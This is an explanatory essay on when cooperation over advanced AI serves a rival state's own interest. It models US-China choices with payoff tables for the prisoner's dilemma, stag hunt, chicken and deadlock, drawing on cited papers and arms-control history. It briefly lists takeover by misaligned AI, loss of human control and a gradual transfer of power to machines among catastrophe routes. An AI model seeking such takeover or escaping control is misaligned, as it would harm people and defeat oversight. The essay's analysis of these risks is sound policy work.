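# When cooperation on AI is in a state's own strategic interest

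## What does it mean for cooperation to be a state's best response?

Governments are building advanced artificial intelligence (AI) into their armed forces, intelligence services and economies. The leading powers, above all the United States and China, are competing to stay ahead, or at least not to fall behind. Each also faces risks that a rival's systems could cause as easily as its own, from accidental escalation between automated forces to a loss of human control over very capable models. Cooperation on AI means that rivals accept limits, follow common rules or work together on safety while still competing. The strategic case for it has to hold for a government that cares only about its own security and prosperity.

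Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes that case precise. Strategists applied it to nuclear weapons around 1960, and economists now apply it to AI.

### Best response, dominance and equilibrium

Suppose two states each choose between restraint and racing. Restraint means keeping AI development or use within agreed limits, and racing means advancing as fast as possible. The result for each state depends on both choices, and its payoff is a number that measures how good that result is by its own standards.

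A state's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what it expects the other side to do. Game theorists call an action a dominant strategy if it is the best response to everything the rival might do. A state that has one can choose without knowing its rival's plans. In an equilibrium, each side's action is a best response to the other's, so neither can gain by changing its action alone, even if the outcome is bad for both. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, apply the same test to a much more elaborate model, in which two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI. The firms in the model maximise profit, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the US and China.

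Four payoffs describe a game in which both states face the same choice: C for mutual restraint, T for racing alone, R for mutual racing and S for restraint alone. (Many textbooks instead use R for the *reward* of mutual cooperation.) Gan (2026) works through an example in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause in AI development. The example's values, shown below, follow from assumed stakes, costs and chances of catastrophe. Gan calls the values illustrative, and no evidence establishes what they should be.

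| The state's own payoff | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | C = 2.5 | S = 0.6 |
| State races | T = 3.2 | R = 1.0 |

If the state expects its rival to restrain, racing brings 3.2 and restraint 2.5, so it races. If it expects the rival to race, racing brings 1.0 and restraint 0.6, so it races again. Racing is the dominant strategy because it is better in both cases, by 0.7 and 0.4, so it is also better on average whatever odds the state puts on them. The rival faces the same payoffs and reasons the same way, so both race and each ends up with 1.0, when each could have had 2.5 if both had restrained.

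This is a prisoner's dilemma, which requires only that the payoffs rank T, C, R, S from best to worst. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs the reasoning of people who favour racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive domain, and then disputes it. The paper sets out the same game with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, and warns against relying on anything but their order. The sizes of the payoffs matter once a state has to weigh chances, such as the chance that its rival catches it cheating.

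Officials reasoned this way before anyone drew the table. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) reproduces a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built a line, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. The army concluded that building was better on balance. Jervis points out that the memorandum omits the possibility that neither side would build, which is C in the table.

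### Strategic reasons and moral ones

A government has a strategic reason to cooperate if cooperating serves its own ends, and a moral reason if cooperating is better for everyone, counting outsiders as well as its own citizens. The two can point in opposite directions, even with the same numbers. Imagine a government in Gan's example that adds its rival's payoff to its own and tries to maximise the sum. Against a restrained rival, restraint yields a total of 5.0 and racing 3.8. Against a racing rival, restraint yields 3.8 and racing 2.0. For this impartial government restraint is the dominant strategy, while for a self-interested one it is racing. (The sum assumes that payoffs in two countries are comparable, which is a large assumption.)

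Moral reasons do not always favour restraint, however. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that someone could defend racing by arguing that the world would be much better off if a particular country won. They argue instead against the claim that racing serves the national interest, because that claim needs fewer assumptions.

Cooperation is usually harder to achieve when each party considers only its own interests. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms count only their own lost profits when disaster strikes, and restraint would be easier to sustain if they also counted the losses to society. An agreement that holds through self-interest alone does not depend on the goodwill of future governments, though it does depend on the payoffs staying roughly the same.

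### Stag hunt, chicken and deadlock

Rearranging the same four numbers gives three other games, and in two of them restraint is sometimes a best response.

| Game | C | T | R | S | Best response to restraint | Best response to racing | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Race | Race | Both race |
| Stag hunt | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Restrain | Race | Both restrain, or both race |
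| Chicken | 2.5 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | Race | Restrain | One races, the other restrains |
| Deadlock | 1.0 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 0.6 | Race | Race | Both race |

(The table leaves out equilibria in which the players choose at random.)

In Rousseau's stag hunt, hunters who work together will catch a stag and all eat well, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Jervis applies this to states and ranks their outcomes from best to worst: mutual disarmament, staying armed while others disarm, an arms race, and disarming while others stay armed. Restraint is the best response to restraint because no state gains by exploiting a cooperative partner, but racing is still the best response to racing. Two states that both prefer mutual disarmament can therefore end up in an arms race because neither is sure of the other, and a state that voices its doubts gives the other a reason to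 doubt it too.

In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* notes that the outcomes are ranked as in the prisoner's dilemma, but with the last two reversed. In an AI race with this ranking, mutual racing is worse for a state than falling behind, so a state that is certain its rival will race does best to hold back. This restraint is a best response but hardly cooperation, because one side concedes and the other gets ahead. Each side therefore has a motive to look as if it will never hold back.

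Deadlock looks like the prisoner's dilemma from outside, because both states race in each. But in deadlock at least one state prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint, so no treaty, however well verified, can make both better off.

The right ordering for rival states and advanced AI is disputed and may vary with the issue. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI safety risks built from game-theoretic scenarios, matches races for capability with the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship with chicken, and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. An ordering can also change when more of the consequences are counted. The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is a deadlock in a single round, where two unsafe developers earn 2 each and two safe ones earn only 1 each. Over the whole race, though, unsafe play builds up a risk of losing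 everything. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. The safe pair does better once the risk of disaster exceeds 9/68, or about 13%, even though players are still tempted to choose the unsafe option in every round.

### How restraint becomes a best response

In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, restraint is never a best response. Anyone arguing that restraint serves a state's interest therefore has to show that the payoffs differ from those of the dilemma, or that something links one side's choice to the other's.

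According to Jervis, cooperation becomes more likely when mutual cooperation brings larger gains, cooperating alone brings smaller losses, taking advantage of the other side brings smaller gains, mutual non-cooperation brings larger losses, or each side expects more cooperation from the other. In the running example, lowering T below 2.5 turns the dilemma into a stag hunt. Raising S above 1.0, or making mutual racing so dangerous that R drops below 0.6, turns it into chicken. Expecting more cooperation doesn't change a state's best response in a single round of the original game, because racing is better even against a rival that cooperates. In a stag hunt, however, these expectations determine the result. Jervis adds that this single-round logic no longer holds when the game repeats indefinitely, because each side can make its future conduct depend on what the other does now.

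An agreement with inspections lowers the expected payoff from cheating. In Gan's model, a country that learns in time of a rival's secret advance can restart its own programme, which leaves the cheater with R (1.0) instead of T (3.2). If the chance of timely detection were one half, a secret advance would be worth 2.1 on average, compared with 2.5 for compliance. Setting aside the cost of inspections, compliance would then be the best response to compliance, even for a government as selfish as before. Mutual racing would also remain an equilibrium, so the agreement makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

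### The security dilemma

The payoffs so far could describe states that want to dominate each other or states that only want to be safe. Jervis's main point is that states that only want to be safe can get into an arms race too, because many of the ways a state tries to make itself more secure make other states less secure. He calls this the security dilemma. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbors. States have fewer defenses that don't threaten others, and no world government to protect them if they give up the ones that do.

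Jervis's example is the naval rivalry before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet to protect its shipping, and any fleet strong enough for that could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade. The British saw the new German navy as purely offensive (with some reason, he thinks) and overlooked how threatening their own looked to Germany. Similarly, a government that trains a stronger AI system to protect itself against a rival's system gives the rival a reason to train a stronger one.

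How much this matters depends a good deal on S, the payoff from restraint alone. A state that can survive betrayal can wait and see. Jervis compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, as an island, could take a relaxed view of trouble on the Continent and stop an aggressor once its intentions were clear. Austria had strong neighbours on every side and would have been in grave danger by then, so it interfered in their affairs, over Britain's objections.

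Wagner (1983), however, contends in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* that neither the prisoner's dilemma nor the stag hunt is generally an adequate model of why states fail to cooperate. Two-action games do leave out a lot, including bargaining over terms and partial compliance. Wars also differ in their causes. In a later essay, *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, Jervis contrasts 1914, when threats may have bred insecurity and war, with the British conciliation that ended in war in 1939. Reassurance helps with a frightened rival but can be disastrous with an aggressive one, and a government often cannot tell which it faces.

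### Arms control as cooperation between enemies

The idea that enemies might cooperate on weapons out of self-interest took shape in the United States around 1960. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin based arms control on the recognition that potential enemies have a common interest in the military field itself. As Jervis explains, this went well beyond the idea that the superpowers could find something to negotiate about. Schelling and Halperin claimed that the two sides had major reasons to cooperate on military policy, where most people saw the sharpest conflict. They also held that arms control was part of security policy, not a substitute for it.

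Surprise attack was the central case. If striking first gives a large advantage, even a peaceful state may attack because it fears the other side is about to. Both would be safer if each had forces that could survive a first strike, so each has an interest in the other feeling secure.

The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, summarises the book's three aims as avoiding a war that neither side wants, reducing the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the scope and violence of war if it comes. Reducing the number of weapons is not one of these aims, and Schelling (1961), in *The Future of Arms Control*, wrote that it was not even clear that arms control would lower the level of armament.

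States that practise arms control still compete, sometimes through the agreement itself. *The Purposes of Arms Control* cites the naval treaties between the world wars, in which the United States and Britain imposed a ten-to-six ratio in naval strength on Japan. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, recalls that in 1961, the year Schelling published his book on arms control with Halperin, Schelling also advised President Kennedy that any use of nuclear weapons over Berlin should serve as bargaining, by raising the risk for Moscow. Gavin finds this advice hard to reconcile with Schelling's work on arms control. At the least, a signature on an arms control treaty is poor evidence that the signatories trust each other.

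### What states could cooperate on

Cooperation on AI covers measures that ask very different things of a government. From the least demanding to the most, they include:

1. Incident hotlines. The parties keep every capability they have and promise only to talk when something goes wrong. The United States and China agreed to set up such a channel in September 2026, according to the statements by both governments that ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes.
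2. Shared safety research. Rivals exchange work on making AI systems less likely to cause harm, or commit to doing equal amounts of it. In Gan's model, matched safety research during a pause raises the value of cooperating and weakens the pull of a secret advance.
3. Rules on military use. One scenario in *GT-HarmBench* has a defence minister negotiating a verifiable limit on drones that can find and kill targets without human confirmation. Mutual limits preserve rough parity and make accidental escalation less likely, but the side that presses ahead alone gains a decisive edge in the air, so the scenario is a prisoner's dilemma.
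4. Capability limits. States agree on how powerful their most advanced systems may become, or how quickly. The limit can move: in the "pacing" that Fudenberg and Koh study, two evenly matched developers that have reached the level which safety research can handle advance only as fast as that level rises.
5. A verified pause. Development at the frontier stops, and each side checks that the other has stopped. Gan describes Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, under which the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each would declare its compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI runs on), and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres.

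Each measure has its own C, T, R and S, so the conditions under which a state gains from it also differ. The same two states can be in a stag hunt over the hotline and in a prisoner's dilemma over the pause. A government that answers the hotline while its rival ignores it loses very little, and it is hard to see what the rival gains. But a government that pauses while its rival secretly advances may permanently lose its strategic position, so it needs a way to detect the advance and enough time to respond.

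## Which game are rival states playing over advanced AI?

People disagree most about the development of the most capable systems. Many see a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state gains by racing while its rival holds back (T above C), but mutual restraint is better than a race (C above R). People who see a stag hunt deny the first condition, and people who see a deadlock deny the second.

### The case for racing

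Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the case for racing from statements by AI companies, US officials and commentators. It has four premises:

1. AGI, or something about as powerful, is feasible soon.
2. Whoever controls it while rivals do not gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all of them.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend on who holds that advantage.
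4. A rival is already racing, or is likely to.

If one state can gain a decisive advantage, the payoff for racing while the rival holds back (T) is very high, because the winner has no one to fear. The payoff for holding back while the rival races (S) is very low, because the loser is at the winner's mercy. If the rival is racing, the state can only get S or the payoff when both race (P), and it races because P is better than S.

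None of this shows whether racing is better or worse for both sides than mutual restraint. Supporters of racing often add two claims about that comparison. They say that AGI could cure diseases and speed up growth, so delay would postpone those benefits, and that researchers may need advanced systems to learn how to align them (make them act as their users and designers intend), so delay may add little safety. Someone who fully accepts both claims has a reason to rank R above C. With that ranking, the game is a deadlock, even between two states that wish each other well.

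### How well do the premises hold up?

Feasibility is the hardest premise to fault. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant it, and AI progress since they wrote has only strengthened it.

The decisive advantage is much less certain. Supporters of racing seem to imagine a capability level at which the leader dominates a rival just one level behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that dominance might instead require a very large gap, say level 30 against level 15, which is hard to open. Catching up may be easier than advancing the frontier. Rivals can train their own models on a leader's outputs, and a capable state can probably steal the leader's model outright because AI companies have such weak security. A state that fears being left behind can also resort to sabotage.

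*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reaches a similar view while assuming that AGI is imminent or already here. A country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence at a lower cost than the alternatives, and sometimes that might not work. CNAS also recommends that the United States prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first, which makes sense only if the country in second place can recover.

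The obvious reply is that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research, could quickly turn a small lead into an enormous one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid development makes it more likely that nobody controls the result, in which case no state wins. This lowers the value of winning but does little to reassure a state that is behind, because even a modest chance of its rival gaining lasting dominance could frighten its government and justify a great deal of effort.

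If such an advantage exists, a rival who held it would almost certainly be a grave threat. But holding it would not necessarily make a state safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five routes to catastrophe, and solving alignment would close off only one of them, takeover by misaligned AI. The other four are deliberate misuse, preventive war, a cascade of social disruptions, and a gradual transfer of power to machines.

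Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, talent was moving between countries, and developers were publishing many leading models for anyone to run. Supporters of racing point to China's companies. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites the American Enterprise Institute, which drew attention to a roadmap towards superintelligence from Alibaba's chief executive, with more than $53 billion in investment. By August 2026 CNAS judged that AGI was moving up Beijing's list of priorities but was not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. So the evidence that China's policy has been to race is weak so far, though China is moving in that direction, and a state that races because it wrongly believes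 its rival is racing may cause the rival to start.

### From prisoner's dilemma to stag hunt in four tables

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the payoffs that the case for racing implies and revise one entry at a time.

| Argument added | C | T | R | S | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the case for racing) | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Racing multiplies the dangers | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
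| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | C and T tie |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Stag hunt |

**R falls from 2 to 1.** Racing leaves less time for laws, treaties and institutions to adapt, and they can't be sped up as easily as software. It also undermines safety research. A test for dangerous capabilities is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping when a system fails it. And if development is twice as fast, each generation of AI has half as long to help with safety research before the next one replaces it.

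These are good reasons to think that a race would be worse than its supporters expect, but they don't change either state's best response, which is still to race whatever the rival does. They do widen the gap between C and R, so they count against the game being deadlock.

Only R falls here, but T should fall too, because a state that races alone also cuts corners and would be hurt by a catastrophe it caused. If T had also lost a point, the next step would have lowered it to 2, below C, and the game would already be a stag hunt.

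**T falls from 4 to 3**, reflecting the doubts about decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is true if "dominant" means strictly dominant. But racing is still weakly dominant, because it does as well as restraint against a restrained rival and better against a racing one, by 1 to 0. A state with even the slightest doubt about its rival's restraint would therefore still race.

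The same doubts are a reason to raise S, which stays at 0. If a state that falls behind can copy, steal or catch up, then holding back alone is less disastrous than advocates of racing assume. If S rose above 1, restraint would be the best response even to a racing rival.

C rises from 3 to 5 because cooperation would allow joint safety research and common rules and, unlike racing, would be unlikely to increase the risk of war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also see some merit in deterring rivals with threats of sabotage, but they are unsure whether states should rely on it.

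This change makes the game a stag hunt, but C now means something slightly different. In the opening table it was the payoff when two states simply didn't race. Now it is the payoff when they have a working agreement, with ways to check and enforce it, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that concrete proposals for strong enough enforcement are scarce. The argument therefore supports only the conclusion that, if two states could get such an agreement, each would want to keep it as long as the other did.

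They don't say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens. They argue instead that no rival is certain to race, and that a state that races makes its rival more likely to follow. A payoff table in which both sides choose at once can't represent that influence, so the claim about influence has to count as a separate argument.

### Where the boundary lies

A RAND model puts the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt on either side of a single line. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume that exactly one of two countries will develop AGI. The first to do so gets A and the other gets B. If both go at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance drops to x, which is below one half. And if either accelerates, both pay a cost c for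 the added danger. A country's payoffs are then:

- C = 0.5A + 0.5B
- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- R = 0.5A + 0.5B − c
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

Subtracting C from T leaves (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. The first term is a country's average gain from accelerating alone, which equals the increase in its chance of being first times the value of being first rather than second. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if that gain exceeds c, and a stag hunt if c is larger.

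Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is a quarter, so that accelerating alone is worth 2. With c at 1, the payoffs are C = 6, T = 7, R = 5 and S = 3, which is a prisoner's dilemma. With c at 3, they are C = 6, T = 5, R = 3 and S = 1, which is a stag hunt. In both cases R is 2 higher than S. The full cost of the danger, c, falls on both countries as soon as one accelerates, so it cancels out of that comparison. However large c becomes, a country that expects its rival to accelerate does better to accelerate too. Two racers seem quite likely to be more dangerous than one, and Abraham and colleagues note that this would change the game.

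In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, Babic and Wong (2026), philosophers at the University of Hong Kong, also arrive at the stag hunt, but by a different argument. They argue that AI doesn't fit the model of a race, in which two parties compete for something only one can have, because one country's use of an AI model doesn't stop another from using it. For example, anyone can run the models that the Chinese company DeepSeek releases. The "stag" in their version is partly the avoidance of dangerous mistakes, such as escalation after one side overestimates the other, and partly the gains from commercial development.

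This works well for medicine or trade. It is less convincing for military power, where one side's improvement can be the other's loss even if both run the same software. A shareable good also doesn't guarantee that C exceeds T, since a state might gain from sharing but gain more by taking what others share and holding back its own best work.

The game can also depend on which decision the states face. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, separates building nuclear weapons from using them. Suppose building lowers a state's payoff by 1, and a state that builds alone can take 2 from its rival. Building alone then brings 1, neither building brings 0, both building brings −1, and being the only one without weapons brings −2. These payoffs make building a prisoner's dilemma. Given a few assumptions, using the weapons under mutual assured destruction is a stag hunt, because neither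 side gains by firing first. Two states could likewise be in a prisoner's dilemma over building a powerful AI system and in a stag hunt over some uses of it.

### Do rivals want stability at all?

A government might reject all of this because it believes its rival doesn't want what an agreement offers. Trachtenberg (2025), a former US deputy under secretary of defense for policy, makes that case about nuclear weapons in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*. He argues that the United States wants stability, by which it means preserving the present world order, while China and Russia want to replace that order. In his view, they will not bargain away their military build-ups, because the build-ups serve that aim.

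Trachtenberg's main historical example is the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. US officials believed the treaty showed that both sides accepted mutual vulnerability, and that it would discourage the Soviet Union from building large offensive forces. Instead, the biggest Soviet build-up of large weapons for striking enemy forces came after the treaty. He also points to a long record of Soviet and Russian violations and recalls the strategist Colin Gray's remark that arms control works best when it is needed least. The United States could easily reach agreements with Britain or France, but has no use for them. Trachtenberg would keep talking to rivals, but he would not expect the talks to produce limits.

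A government can't infer its rival's payoffs from its own, and a deadlock can arise if just one state prefers the race. If leaders in Beijing thought that AI was their best chance of displacing the United States, and that they were likely to win, they could prefer racing to a mutual pause, however sensible a pause looked to Washington.

But much of his evidence fits the prisoner's dilemma at least as well. Signing a treaty and then cheating shows that a state prefers T to C, but not that it prefers R to C. Trachtenberg himself writes that the Soviets used agreements to hold back American technology in areas where they lagged, which would be a reason for them to prefer the treaty to open competition. Whether the United States also gained is a separate question. A state can also want to overturn the world order and still want to avoid being destroyed in a disaster. Abraham and colleagues cite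 nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention as cases in which adversaries accepted restraint because they recognised a common danger. Governments may not recognise such a danger from AI, and one that thinks the danger is exaggerated has little reason to prefer C.

Deadlock can also arise without hostility. Sarah Kreps argues in a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that accelerating AGI development could enhance strategic stability. If she is right, even states that only want to be safe may have less to gain from slowing down together than most of the models assume.

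### Relative gains

Two states that would both benefit from an agreement may still reject it if each cares mainly about doing better than the other. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model this by defining a state's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's. Here ψ (psi) measures rivalry. At 0 the state ignores its rival's capability, and at 1 it cares only about the difference between them. They conclude that the AI arms race is a prisoner's dilemma, but their formula leaves out the harm that misaligned AI might do. Without that harm, the game is a deadlock for any ψ below 1, because both states are worse off if they slow down equally. It becomes a prisoner's dilemma only if the potential harm is also subtracted from each state's security.

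A better test applies ψ to the whole payoff, including the danger. In the prisoner's dilemma from Gan's model of a pause, each state would then value an outcome at its own payoff minus ψ times its rival's. When both restrain, each values that outcome at 2.5 − 2.5ψ. A state that races alone values the outcome at 3.2 − 0.6ψ, because its rival gets only 0.6.

| ψ | C | T | R | S | Gain from mutual restraint (C − R) | Temptation to race alone (T − C) |
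|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.9 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.75 | 1.65 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.6 | 0 | −2.6 | 0 | 2.6 |

In general, the gain from an agreement is 1.5(1 − ψ) and the temptation to break it is 0.7 + 1.9ψ. Greater rivalry (a higher ψ) makes cooperation harder because it both reduces the value of an agreement and increases the reward for breaking it. At ψ = 1 the states gain nothing from an agreement, and above 1 each state prefers the race.

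A state with ψ = 1, however, is indifferent between both countries flourishing and both lying in ruins, because it cares only about the gap between them, which is zero in either case. A general comparing missile counts may think roughly this way, but a government that wants its country to survive wouldn't think this way about a shared catastrophe.

Political scientists have argued for decades about when states judge their gains relative to those of other states. Realists hold that they often do, because a state's first aim is its own security, as The Open University explains. A partner that gains more from a deal may later be a stronger enemy. Joseph Grieco made this argument in 1988 against scholars who expected international institutions to make cooperation easier.

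Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states, but found that it matters much less if the original game isn't a prisoner's dilemma, and less still with more than two competitors. The stag hunt made by swapping C and T in Gan's example supports the first finding only up to a point. It remains a stag hunt until ψ reaches about 0.27, and beyond that it becomes a prisoner's dilemma. To illustrate the second finding, suppose a state cares only about its relative position and gives two rivals equal weight. If it and one rival each gain 1.5 from an agreement while the other gains nothing, it still comes out 0.75 ahead on average. The contest over advanced AI, however, is close to the two-player case.

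*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) shifted the question from what states want to the constraints they face. In its model, a state cares about its own welfare but has to worry about a rival's gains if the rival could use them to attack it. Cooperation breaks down when war would do little enough harm to be a real option. When war would be too destructive, states can let each other gain. Applied to AI, ψ depends on whether a lead can overcome a rival's defences, including its nuclear deterrent, a doubtful premise that the rest of the case for racing also relies on. If it can, small differences are dangerous and ψ is high; if not, a state can tolerate a rival that gains somewhat more.

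That would still leave plenty to fight over. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a blog post that builds on Powell's work, discusses the 1993 border agreement between China and India. The agreement brought some goodwill, but it also confirmed a status quo that China had largely imposed, so India got less than it wanted. A limit on AI would raise the same problem, because any terms would suit one state better than the other. The Open University's *China and the USA* notes that even many realists expect relative gains to matter more against a powerful, antagonistic rival and less elsewhere. On that view, ψ is probably well above zero between Washington and Beijing, though nobody has measured it.

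### Which additions to the game favour cooperation?

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, models the contest between the United States and China in stages. It begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is for each state to sabotage the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might make possible, repeated play, and the option of a preemptive strike. Each addition makes competition fiercer and the situation less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes cumulative risks, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

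A wonder weapon increases the prize for coming first and the penalty for coming second, so T rises and S falls. The option of striking first makes waiting dangerous. The effect of repetition is more surprising, since repetition usually helps cooperation by letting each side punish the other later. One reason it might help less here, according to Abraham and colleagues, is that AGI arrives only once, and there may be no later round in which to punish anyone.

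Cumulative risk works differently because the winner of the race also bears it. It lowers the payoff from racing, whether one state races or both do, and if the risk is large enough, mutual restraint becomes more attractive than either. The cooperation Root has in mind supports nonproliferation, which is narrower than halting the race. Two states could work together to keep dangerous systems from everyone else while still competing with each other.

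Shared danger doesn't always have this effect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a winner-takes-all contest to deploy AGI first. The first mover invests I and wins a prize V with probability π, the chance that its system is aligned. Otherwise, it loses D in a global catastrophe. If the second mover gets no share of the prize, the first mover's expected payoff is πV − (1 − π)D − I. But a state that lets its rival go first, with an equally risky system, faces the same expected loss of (1 − π)D. The difference between going first and going second is therefore πV − I, which doesn't depend on D. With π at one half, V at 10, I at 1 and D at 100, going first is worth −46 and going second −50. Each state would rather be the one to deploy, although both would be far better off if neither did.

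This result holds only if the rival would deploy anyway, and just as dangerously. If one state's restraint makes its rival wait, or gives the rival time to build a safer system, D affects the state's choice again. Abraham and colleagues' model has the same feature. A shared danger can remove the temptation to exploit a restrained rival, but it gives a state no reason to hold back if the rival's racing would bring about the whole danger anyway.

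Roussel and colleagues combine several of these readings in one model. Two states choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The outcome falls into one of four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, each state pauses whatever the other does. In Trust, they are in a stag hunt. In Preemption, which includes the prisoner's dilemma and other games, the only stable outcome is a race. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

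Which game the states are playing depends on how much losing control of the technology would harm them, how much the winner would gain over the loser, how far ahead the leader is, and how certain they are that superintelligence can be built. A mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller, and also when states are moderately uncertain whether anyone can succeed. Near-equal rivals are the most likely to end up playing Preemption.

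Roussel and colleagues stress that states act on the harms they perceive, and think the perceived harm from losing control of AI is rising. They cite warnings from leading researchers and a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But the payoffs in the game are those of governments, which can share the public's worry and still fear their rivals more.

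## How does putting AI into armed forces change what states gain from restraint?

A government can believe that military AI is dangerous and still gain nothing by holding back, because the gain depends on who would suffer the harm. In the prisoner's dilemma from Gan's model of a pause, restraint could mean keeping a military AI system out of service, and racing could mean fielding it. If the system also does damage worth 0.8, an arbitrary figure, each state's payoffs depend on where that damage falls.

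| Who bears the 0.8 | C | T | R | S | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the starting point) | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Any state that fields the system | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Restraint is dominant |
| Both states, but only if both field it | 2.5 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Chicken |
| Both states, as soon as either fields it | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | Stag hunt |
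| A state without it, to the gain of a rival that has it | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.0 | −0.2 | Prisoner's dilemma |

States need no treaty to give up a system that harms only its owner, because each is better off without it whatever the rival does. If a system instead transfers 0.8 in payoff from the state that lacks it to the state that has it, the temptation to race alone (T − C) grows from 0.7 to 1.5. Most military uses of AI have several of these effects at once, so which game the states are playing depends on which effect is largest.

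### Less time to decide

In Perry World House's collection on the AGI race, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage warns of a "flash war", the military counterpart of the 2010 stock market flash crash. Automated systems on the two sides would react to each other and do serious harm before anyone understood what was happening. Diplomats would have no time to intervene, and even a hotline might be too slow unless governments had prepared for this kind of crisis.

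A flash war in the full sense requires both sides to have automated their forces, so the danger mainly lowers R, the payoff when both automate. T, the payoff from automating alone, falls less, because a rival that still moves at human speed leaves time to stop, and the faster side gains an edge. S, the payoff from holding back alone, falls because the rival has that edge. States therefore gain more from mutual restraint than before (C − R grows), but each is still tempted to automate alone.

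In the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND says there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. If that remains true, R falls by less than Brundage fears. But the evidence comes from wars that people chose to start, and even a deliberate war can escalate faster than leaders intended once machines choose the responses.

Nuclear early warning is different because one side's mistake is enough to endanger both. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) cites many occasions on which American or Soviet systems falsely reported an attack. An AI system that made such errors more often, or that officers trusted too readily, would lower T, R and S and push the game towards a stag hunt. A more accurate system would raise all three, and each state should want its rival to have one. States therefore have reason to avoid unreliable systems and to keep decisions with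 people, but not to keep AI out of early warning altogether.

AI that could find a rival's hidden missiles and submarines would raise T and lower S, because a state that could destroy them all in a first strike would have little retaliation to fear. The political scientist James Fearon, also in the Perry World House collection, doubts that AI will make such a strike reliable. An enormous number of things would have to go right the first time, with no realistic test beforehand, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random or smuggle them into the attacker's cities. On this view, a nuclear power that falls behind in AI can still deter invasion, which limits how far S can fall. But Fearon expects states unsure of their deterrent to build more weapons and change how they deploy them, and the added expense and danger would lower R.

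### How language models behave in simulated crises

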